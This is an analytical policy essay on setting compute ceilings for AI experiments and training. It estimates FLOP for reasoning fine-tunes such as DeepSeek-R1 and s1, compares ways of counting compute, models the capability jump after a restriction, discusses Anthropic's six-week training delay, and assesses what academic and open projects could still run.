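*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how a company turned a near-frontier base model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to the pre-trained V3, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong high-school math students, up from 15.6% before this training. R1 itself went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

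In a later version of the paper, DeepSeek reported using 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 147,000 for the whole path from V3 to R1, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that V3's pre-training took 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip, so turning V3 into R1 took about 5.5% as many. DeepSeek's total excludes its preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which gave it the confidence to scale up.

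The FLOP count is harder to estimate. Epoch AI published its estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP before DeepSeek disclosed how many answers the model generated. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per training step and warned that this was its largest source of error. The real number was 512, over 10,400 steps. With these figures, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for R1-Zero if the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, and 1.3 × 10^22 if they averaged 8,000.

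An estimate based on chip-hours is much higher. If the chips had worked as efficiently as they did in V3's pre-training, 101,000 hours would have produced about 10^23 FLOP. They were probably much less efficient, because generating answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning may therefore have used slightly less or slightly more than the middle ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, but an inspector who estimated its compute from chip time could have put it at ten times that ceiling.

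### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) soon showed in *s1* that a model can learn to reason at length with far less training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions generated by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. An experiment under the lowest ceiling could include 40 such runs.

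They also changed how the finished model answers. When it was about to stop thinking, their software added the word "Wait", and the model continued and often corrected itself. The table compares the result with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, and with a version of the same Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, mostly from R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions) |
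|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1 with longer thinking | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| The same family of model, 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 73.3% |

The AIME column is a rough measure, since the test has only 30 problems and s1's total gain is nine more correct answers. On the science questions, which require more knowledge, s1 remained well behind o1-preview. Forcing the model to think longer stopped helping after about six extensions, and too many sent it into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match 800,000. Their compute figure also omits data preparation. They generated solutions to 59,000 questions and had two models attempt the questions so they could discard the easy ones.

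A thesis that draws on the same project, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), concludes that the ability to reason is "latent in pretrained weights". *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by comparing three public models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, each trained version and its original preferred a different next token in only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained version usually preferred the original's second or third choice, and these differences clustered where the original was unsure how to continue.

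When the researchers replaced the original model's choice at only those positions, it scored as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning. Random replacements didn't help. A LoRA correction with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model reproduced the trained version's accuracy, but it learned from that version's outputs, so it depended on reinforcement learning that had already been done.

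Their own method avoids that step. It collects a few hundred attempts by the original model and keeps problems that the model solves only some of the time. It then trains the model, at the positions where it is uncertain, to prefer the continuations that led to correct answers. With minutes of training on one chip, the models matched or beat versions trained with full reinforcement learning, at about a thousandth of the cost. Ten minutes on an H100 is at most 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

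Akgül and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their method can't teach a model to solve problems it always fails. Still, their results support the view that most of the value of such a fine-tune comes from pre-training, which a rule on new compute doesn't cover.

Training for longer, more varied tasks takes more compute. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information over many steps, using about 240 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and about 1,536 for reinforcement learning. The next table includes both and assumes H100s running at full speed, so the actual compute was probably lower. The estimates for copying R1 into smaller models use Epoch AI's figure of about 4 billion tokens and assume that the model trains on them two or three times.

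| Work on an existing model | Approximate FLOP | Lowest example ceiling that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues' method, ten minutes on one chip | At most 6 × 10^17 | 10^21 |
| s1, 32 billion parameters | At most 2.5 × 10^19 | 10^21 |
| Copying R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters | 4 × 10^20 | 10^21 |
| *Glasseek*, fine-tuning | At most 9 × 10^20 | 10^21 |
| Copying R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters | 2 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
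| *Glasseek*, reinforcement learning | At most 5 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^21 to 10^23 | 10^22 or 10^24 |

### What large-scale reinforcement learning adds

Frontier developers appear to be moving towards much more reinforcement learning, as Barnett expected in 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, as the usual way to develop reasoning across many kinds of task. Leading companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how large reinforcement learning's share has become. If it were a tenth of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train a model, it would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the highest example ceiling.

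Training a model on a stronger model's output takes the least compute of any way to transfer skills. Epoch AI thinks it can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tests, though it calls the evidence patchy. The savings depend on the task and can be much larger on single tests. They shrink as the copy gets smaller. Copies of R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Copies may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Most importantly, copying mainly helps a developer catch up with an existing model.

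A low ceiling would therefore still let developers specialise existing models, copy skills into smaller ones, and improve tools and prompts. It would stop the long reinforcement learning runs that probably account for much of the recent progress in general ability. But checkpoints from 2026 already include such training, so a developer who fine-tuned one under a ceiling would start with the resulting abilities.

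### A frontier checkpoint under the two ways of counting

Suppose a laboratory wants to do three things with the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model. The first is an interpretability test, which examines the model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers. Running the model on a million tokens for this test takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The second is the fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP, and the third is a reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

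Marginal counting, which counts only new compute, allows the first two under every example ceiling. The fine-tune adds only 1/50,000 to the compute used to train the model. Even under the lowest ceiling, a laboratory could run any number of these fine-tunes, each with a different aim, and keep the best.

Under cumulative counting, which includes the compute used to train the checkpoint, the fine-tune counts as slightly more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 times the highest ceiling and 50,000 times the lowest. The interpretability test is also illegal if the rule covers running models as well as training them. Cumulative counting also prohibits a standard safety test in which researchers fine-tune a model on harmful examples to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards. With 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the fine-tuning itself would take about 10^19 FLOP, a hundredth of the lowest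 ceiling.

A ceiling that covered only training would let researchers keep examining frontier models, but not run the fine-tuning test. It also would not cover prompting or the programs that let a model plan, use tools or check its own work. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from its definition of the methods behind frontier models.

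The table includes the two original methods and three possible compromises.

| Rule | Interpretability test, 6 × 10^17 | Fine-tune, 10^21 | Reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal counting, ceiling of 10^21 | Allowed | Allowed, at the limit | Banned |
| Cumulative counting, any example ceiling | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Separate limit of 10^23 for further training | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
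| New compute up to 1% of the original | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| New compute up to a third of the original | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

None of these rules separates the safety test from a fine-tune of the same size that makes the model more capable.

### A separate limit for further training

MIRI's draft already sets such a limit, capping further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. The cap covers any training of such a model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by calling the work continued pre-training. Above 10^22 FLOP, the general requirements for approval and approved techniques also apply.

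The limit would stop large reinforcement learning runs but few of the gains described above that need little compute. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion tokens. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Anthropic's Claude, an amount that one analyst thought could meaningfully improve a model. The limit would let a company train on all of those tokens four times. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would still allow training on about 4.5 billion tokens, close to the amount that was enough to copy R1's skills.

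MIRI's draft doesn't monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI accepts the risk that a method discovered secretly after the agreement could produce superintelligence with that little compute. The risk is greater when the run can start from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues name innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to their agreement, partly because there might be little warning.

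Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the limit hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days without leaving the unmonitored range. To stop a fine-tune like s1, inspectors would have to find a job that takes one H100 about seven hours and costs around $14.

The draft also allows officials to approve larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. This exception would cover the safety test in the example above, but officials would have to judge the test's purpose.

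### Control of access to weights

Governments could instead regulate who may work with the most capable checkpoints. A company or public body would keep the weights at a monitored site, and outside researchers would send in their experiments. The custodian could allow interpretability work and safety tests of any size and refuse fine-tunes that add dangerous abilities. This approach doesn't depend on either way of counting compute, because the custodian can see what each job does. It requires judging the content of experiments, but only for a limited number of models and at the sites that hold them.

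Controlling a model's weights isn't enough if outsiders can still collect its output. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, which they could do without access to its weights. Whoever controls the weights would also have to limit large-scale collection of answers or offer the strongest models only to selected customers.

Access control comes too late for models already released, because nobody can recall the copies. It would depend on stopping future releases, and companies have changed their release policies in both directions. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving away from open releases. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches a hazardous level, because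 others may improve it later. For open weights, the buffer would have to allow for every improvement method found after release.

### A limit based on the original compute

A share rule limits further training to a fraction of the compute used to train the checkpoint. The European one-third rule would allow 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of further training on the example model, 17 times the highest ceiling. A 1% rule would allow 5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

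Any fixed percentage gives the largest allowance to the models that used the most compute, which are usually the most capable. Under the 1% rule, a student with a small model trained on 10^21 FLOP could add only 10^19, while the owner of the frontier model could add 50,000 times as much. Regulators could instead set lower limits for models that used more compute, for example by allowing 10^23 FLOP on checkpoints trained on less than 10^24 and 10^20 on those trained on more than 10^25. Small experiments on frontier models would remain legal, and s1 would still fit under the lower limit.

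An inspector applying either version has to know which checkpoint a run started from, and public models often have inconsistent records of their origin. A developer could also train a new, smaller model entirely on the output of a large open one. That run starts from random weights, so there is no original compute to calculate a share of unless the rule also counts the compute used to train the model that produced the data.

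## Would research done below the ceiling cause a jump when the ceiling is lifted?

Researchers who obeyed a ceiling could still run small experiments and fine-tune existing models, so their methods would keep improving. If the agreement also capped training runs, developers couldn't use those methods in the largest models until it ended, but could then use them at once. Progress that a restriction holds back in this way is called an overhang.

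A ceiling on experiments alone would create little overhang. Companies could still train commercial models of any size, and they would put each improvement into the next model, as they do now. An overhang builds up when an agreement also limits training, as MIRI's draft does.

### What builds up during a restriction

Part of the overhang is hardware, which a ceiling on experiments doesn't affect. Chipmakers keep designing faster chips and companies keep building data centres, so the largest training run a company can afford continues to grow. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that states expecting a ban may also stockpile chips so that they still have unmonitored computing power afterwards.

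Another part is the methods that researchers have already confirmed in a series of runs on small models, such as a new optimizer, a better mix of training data or a set of tuned hyperparameters. Developers could use them in a large run as soon as the restriction ended.

The rest of this research consists of ideas that still need a large test. A small run may have been inconclusive, or researchers may suspect that a design helps only very large models. Developers would need time to find out which ideas work, so any benefit would come later, and some ideas would fail.

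### Why a short pause may gain little time

Calero, who proposed a yearly limit on each company's research compute, bases much of his case on the overhang. His example is a six-month pause on training models above a certain capability, like the one the Future of Life Institute called for in an open letter after GPT-4's release. During the pause, chips become cheaper and methods improve. When it ends, the same money buys a larger run, and each operation achieves more. The prospect of bigger gains also attracts more investment. Capability then rises faster than it would have without the pause, though Calero doesn't expect it to catch up completely to where it would have been.

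He judges a slowdown by the time it adds in what he calls the critical window, the range of capabilities just before the dangerous ones. Preparation does the most good there because researchers can study systems close to those they fear. A pause that ends before the window only delays it. If the rapid catch-up falls inside the window, people have less time to prepare than if nobody had paused. They lose more time if the pause was long or strict, or if it ended shortly before the window.

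Calero thinks a slowdown is useful only if it continues while capabilities pass through the window. But the longer a restriction lasts, the more the overhang grows. The forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries could reach it, and whoever broke the limit would gain more. Eventually, governments would have to either loosen the limit or restrict inputs such as new chip factories and academic research. Calero expects restricting those inputs to be very costly.

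Calero's graphs show assumed curves, not measurements, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size.

### A simple model of the jump

Let a be the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability each year. Let h be the yearly growth in the largest run that a developer could afford, and T the length of the restriction in years. When the restriction ends, the first unrestricted run equals the largest earlier run multiplied by

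jump = a^T × h^T

Epoch AI estimated that pre-training methods become three times as compute-efficient each year. At that rate, after five years, matching a training run with the old methods would take 3^5, or 243, times as much compute.

The hardware part depends on spending. If companies keep spending the same amount on their largest run and performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, hardware contributes a factor of 3.7 over five years, for a total of about 900. If the largest run instead grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, hardware contributes a factor of 390, for a total of about 95,000.

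The figure of 243 applies if the ceiling doesn't slow research at all. The next table compares it with three slower rates. One applies if a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP blocks a third of progress, roughly the upper estimate from Barnett's catalogue of past innovations. Another is based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that efficiency at a constant 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months. The last includes only their scale-invariant changes, which gave a combined gain of 2.6 over about 11 years.

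| Progress that continues below the ceiling | Yearly factor | Jump after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 | 3 | 243 | 59,000 |
| Two-thirds of it | 2.1 | 2.1 | 39 | 1,500 |
| Gains measured at a constant 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 | 1.9 | 25 | 600 |
| Scale-invariant changes only | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Even if the scale-invariant changes had given a tenfold gain over those 11 years, five years at that pace would give less than a threefold jump.

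The part of the jump that comes from research depends most on how much progress continues below the ceiling. Shortening the restriction from five years to four divides the 243 figure by three, while assuming that only scale-invariant gains accumulate divides it by about 160. Assumptions about hardware matter almost as much, but no rule on experiments can change the part of the jump that comes from hardware.

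The lowest rate is probably too low because it leaves out the Transformer, which already helped in tiny runs. The gains at a constant 10^18 FLOP came mostly from the Transformer, so Patel and Han's results are a better guide to a period without such a discovery. If their gains from recipes and data multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 23-fold over five. A jump of a few dozen-fold after five years therefore seems more plausible than either extreme, although better data may help large models less than small ones. AI agents could raise the figure considerably. If they doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, which would compound to about 59,000-fold over five years.

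The formula compares the first unrestricted run with the best model from before the restriction, but legal models would also have improved. Suppose the largest runs used 10^26 FLOP when the agreement began, the agreement capped training at 10^24, and better methods made training three times as efficient each year. After five years, the best legal model would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so it would have passed the old frontier. The first unrestricted run, with 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods, would match 9 × 10^28. That is 900 times the old frontier but 370 times the best legal model. The factor of 370 would be the same if all research had stopped, because it is the ratio of the unrestricted run's compute to the cap.

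The danger of lifting the ceiling is that developers could make several years of progress in the months it takes to train one model, so safety researchers would have little chance to study systems of intermediate capability. The new models would not necessarily be more capable than they would have been without an agreement, because unrestricted developers would have had the same years of better chips and methods, and probably more money.

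### How enforcement weakens as efficiency improves

Better methods also make a limit easier to break while it is still in force. At full speed, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year. The table shows how many chips could match a run of that size within a year as methods improve.

| Progress in methods | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
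| Threefold a year | 3,200 | 1,100 | 120 | 13 |
| Doubling every 13 months | 3,200 | 1,700 | 470 | 130 |
| Scale-invariant changes only | 3,200 | 2,900 | 2,500 | 2,100 |

At the threefold rate, the number of chips needed falls below 100 a little after three years, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle below that level. It falls below their draft's unmonitored limit of 16 before the end of the fifth year. If only scale-invariant gains accumulated, inspectors would still be looking for data centres with about 2,000 chips after five years. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, because if computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, the price of 16 H100s' computing power would fall from about $500,000 to about $135,000 in five years.

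Barnett argues that regulators can respond to this decline on monitored clusters by lowering the training threshold, but that this won't work once dangerous models need so little compute that small, unmonitored clusters can train them. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model. Governments can search for hidden chips, but they can't make researchers forget a method. Barnett rates most failures to track hardware as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

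Better distributed training, which splits one run among separate sites, would add to the problem by letting a cheater combine several individually legal clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run produces. Reducing the permitted size would require more intrusive inspections, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

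The reward for cheating would grow at the same time. A government with 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, a third of the old frontier run. After five years at the threefold rate, the same chips would do the work of 76 such runs in a year. A single breach could also have permanent effects, because a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

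These effects strengthen Barnett's and the MIRI drafters' case for restricting research itself, if research under a ceiling stays close to its usual pace. In the model, six months at the threefold rate gives a factor of only 1.7, which may explain why short restrictions don't need such rules. A pause short enough to hold without limits on research may add little time where Calero thinks time matters most, while a longer one may not hold without them.

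Limits on research would also be hard to enforce. Barnett proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which would fail if they moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres might also hide research programmes. He thinks it helps that fairly few people can advance the frontier, because a government could hardly recruit many of them in secret. But if AI systems could do the research, rules aimed at people would be much less effective. A compute ceiling avoids this weakness because it applies to an experiment whether a person or an AI agent designed it.

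### Why the jump could be smaller or slower

Many ideas need a large test before anyone can rely on them, as Calero accepts. After a restriction, developers would have to test the accumulated ideas at increasing sizes and fix what failed, which would take months rather than years. A test of 10^25 FLOP takes 12 days on 10,000 H100s at full speed. Muon took about nine months, including repairs, to get from a speed-run record to Moonshot's trillion-parameter model. Large tests would therefore spread out the jump after a five-year restriction but not prevent it.

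Money and experience may also stop growing under a ceiling. Calero notes that slower growth in capability would reduce demand for chips over several years, and hardware would then improve more slowly because chipmakers learn by producing in large volumes. If performance per dollar grew 1.1-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, hardware would contribute a factor of 1.6 after five years instead of 3.7. Companies would also earn less from new models and have less to spend on research. Engineers who had not run a large training job for years might need to relearn how to keep one stable. Calero has little confidence in the effect on chips, because it depends on how the industry's customers and investors would react. This effect would do little to shrink the overhang from a six-month pause, because chipmakers and researchers would carry on much as before.

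Governments could also raise the limits in steps. In the example above, the cap is 10^24 FLOP after five years, and companies can afford runs 370 times larger. If regulators raised the cap fourfold each year while affordable runs grew 1.3-fold, the cap would catch up after a little over five years. With methods still improving threefold a year, the effective compute of legal models would grow 12-fold a year. Without any limits, it would grow about tenfold a year, from threefold better methods and a 3.3-fold larger chip stock. Lifting the limits without a jump could therefore take as long as the restriction itself, and inspectors would have to enforce the cap throughout that period, when cheating would be most rewarding.

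Calero prefers gradual limits of this kind to a complete pause. Governments could publish a schedule in advance and change it only when new evidence justified doing so. They could also let a cap rise slowly until training runs hit a physical barrier, such as delays in moving data between chips, at which point the overhang would disappear by itself. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a version based on capability. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), they would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limit one tier at a time, as companies showed they could handle the next tier's risks.

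Regulators could raise the ceiling on experiments before they raise the cap on training runs, for example by moving it from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP one year earlier. Researchers would then find out which of the ideas waiting to be tested work before anyone could use them in a larger model.

Even if a jump followed, the time gained before it would have some value. Governments can set up inspections, and companies can protect their weights against theft, without having a dangerous model to study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends slower progress on similar grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities and that companies must use the time well. Calero also accepts that a full pause could be right if harm might appear abruptly at some level of capability, with no warning of where that level lies, or if preparation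 might take so long that only a pause would allow enough time. His objection to early pauses is therefore strongest if danger grows gradually and researchers can see it coming.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic put off a large training run while its smaller experiments continued. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He also called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

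According to UA.News, the essay's notes say smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

In the simple model, six weeks of improvement in methods is equivalent to having roughly 14% more compute at the threefold rate, and roughly 23% more at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models. The same team estimates that better methods supply a little over half of the yearly gain in capability, so if Anthropic's methods kept improving at full speed, they would recover about three of the six weeks. This agrees with Amodei's statement that the research offsets only part of the delay.

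The true share could be higher or lower. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic would raise it, but the company was also moving people away from improving its models, which would lower it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. This would slow the release of an overhang, because a method that worked in small experiments could not go straight into the next large model.

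Outsiders can't confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing of 26 October, before its shares began trading, that it had put off the work for more than a month. Because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, the post accepts that the company did move something. On the forum LessWrong, where StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pre-training other models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower.

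The case supports the claim that small-scale research continues to produce usable gains during a delay, though this rests on the opinion of the person who runs the company. It provides little evidence about a ceiling. Anthropic set no limit in FLOP, and outsiders don't know how large its "smaller-scale" experiments are, so some may exceed all three example ceilings. The company chose the delay itself, and its competitors were free to continue. It also released new models on 9 November, so its income didn't stop as it might under a long agreement. Six weeks are too short to test whether ideas that need large runs accumulate or whether investment dwindles. Outside estimates of training compute are usually too rough to reveal a gain of 14%.

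Amodei's proposed law would store up progress differently. According to UA.News, he would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards than limit the compute that companies use to improve them. Legal models benefit from every better method under a compute cap, but a capability limit would stop them at the limit however good the methods became. All later progress would then add to the overhang until regulators accepted the safeguards. Amodei would also require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would slow the research that AI agents do, so less progress would build up.

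Anthropic could measure its own overhang without training a second large model. OpenAI used small runs to forecast GPT-4's loss, and Anthropic could do the same for the design it had ready in November and the one it uses in January. It could then convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain. If it published both forecasts, outsiders could see how much its methods improved during the delay.

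## What would a ceiling do to universities and open research?

A per-experiment ceiling would apply to a doctoral student as well as to Anthropic. Universities do research that companies have little reason to pay for, and a few open projects publish the data and code behind whole models so that outsiders can study how the models were made. How much of this work a ceiling would stop depends on how much compute these groups use.

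### What academic groups can run

In the early 2010s, academic laboratories made about 65% of the models in the top quarter by compute for their time. By the early 2020s, their share was about 10%, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia that year.

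Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for one experiment. They could typically use four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for days at a time. Better-equipped groups could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't spread a job over several machines. Four A100s, older Nvidia chips about a third as fast as an H100, can perform at most 7.5 × 10^20 operations in a week, just under the lowest example ceiling.

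Larger studies found similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, although a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the largest hardware set-up from papers at three language processing conferences. The median in 2025 was 1,248 TFLOP/s, the speed of four A100s. The next table shows how long such hardware takes to reach each ceiling at full speed.

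| Hardware | TFLOP/s | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median paper, 2025 | 1,248 | 9 days | 3 months | 25 years |
| 95th percentile, 2020–2025 | 6,048 | 2 days | 19 days | 5 years |
| 16 H100s | 15,840 | 18 hours | 7 days | 2 years |

The figures have errors in both directions. Chen and colleagues could use only the 38.5% of papers that gave both the type and number of chips, and their sample includes papers by company researchers, who tend to have faster hardware. But Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, while 15% had used fewer.

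A ceiling too high to affect universities when governments sign an agreement may soon restrict them. The median set-up in Chen's data was 91 TFLOP/s in 2020, so a typical group would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^22 FLOP. By 2025 such a group needed three months, and another five years of the same growth would cut that to a week. Existing laws with fixed thresholds have the same problem. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But if an agreement also capped the largest runs, a ceiling tied to them would stop rising too.

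### Typical projects in FLOP

Three recent projects show the range of ordinary research. *MoE²-LoRA* (2026) tests a new form of low-rank fine-tuning on one server with eight chips. *OpenMHC* (2026) trains models on data from wearable health devices. *LinMix* (2026) predicts which mixture of training text will work best. It trained about 7,000 proxy models, then tested the predictions on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The LinMix figures below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the figures for the other two projects assume chips running at full speed.

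| Project | Largest run | All runs together |
|---|---|---|
| *MoE²-LoRA* | At most 9 × 10^19 | At most 7 × 10^20 |
| *OpenMHC* | At most 2 × 10^20 (pre-training) | About 4 × 10^21 on A100s |
| *LinMix* | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^22 |

A ceiling of 10^21 FLOP on each run would permit all the LinMix proxies but ban the ten runs with 4 billion parameters, which were the largest tests of the method. If inspectors added up all the runs, the project would also exceed the middle ceiling. Sweeps and exploratory experiments that didn't contribute to the published results used more than half of OpenMHC's 3,600 GPU-hours, and a limit on project totals would count them too.

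Reproducing an older model can also exceed the lower ceilings. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it takes to retrain Pythia, a family of public models, on academic hardware. The 1-billion-parameter version takes 18 days on four A100s, or at most 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The 6.9-billion-parameter version takes 77 days on eight A100s, or at most 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would probably exceed the middle ceiling.

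Most academics don't pre-train models of this size. Only 17% of Khandelwal's respondents reported pre-training experiments, all on models below 1 billion parameters. In Hao's sample, 49% of papers studied how finished models produce answers, 36% studied post-training and 13% studied pre-training. For these groups, how inspectors count compute matters more than where the ceiling is set. *MoE²-LoRA* would be legal under every ceiling if inspectors counted only new compute. Cumulative counting would also include the compute used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and two other public models, which would probably put the project over both lower ceilings.

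### Open projects that train whole models

A few groups outside the large companies train language models from scratch and publish much more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, makes the Olmo models. Marin started at Stanford University. Apertus comes from a Swiss public research initiative, and Lucie 7B was trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

| Run | Approximate FLOP | Lowest example ceiling that permits it |
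|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Lucie 7B | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters (16 billion active) | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | None |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, further pre-training | 1.7 × 10^24 | None |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | None |

The estimates for EngGPT2 and the original Apertus come from their developers' papers, *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Apertus* (2025). The Olmo figure is based on the 6.1 trillion training tokens listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Olmo's developers could have met the limit by training on 15% less text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that they also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic data, which would put the project further over the limit if the rule counted that work.

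Lucie's total compute, like that of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, depends on how the inspector counts it. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 2.3 trillion tokens, which implies about 10^23 FLOP. It also reports 574,564 H100-hours, which at full speed would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the highest ceiling.

Apertus would also exceed the limit on further training in MIRI's draft agreement. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 1.5 million GPU-hours of additional pre-training for the 70-billion-parameter model, a quarter of what the original run used. If the chips worked as efficiently as in the original run, the additional training used 17 times the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows. Switzerland has the hardware for such training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a public machine with 10,752 Nvidia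 GH200 chips, each with a GPU comparable to an H100, but the agreement would prohibit using it for such a model.

Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would continue under supervision. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires developers to give officials access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be on site, and either side may refuse permission. Open projects already publish much of this material, so they would lose less by disclosing it than a company with trade secrets would.

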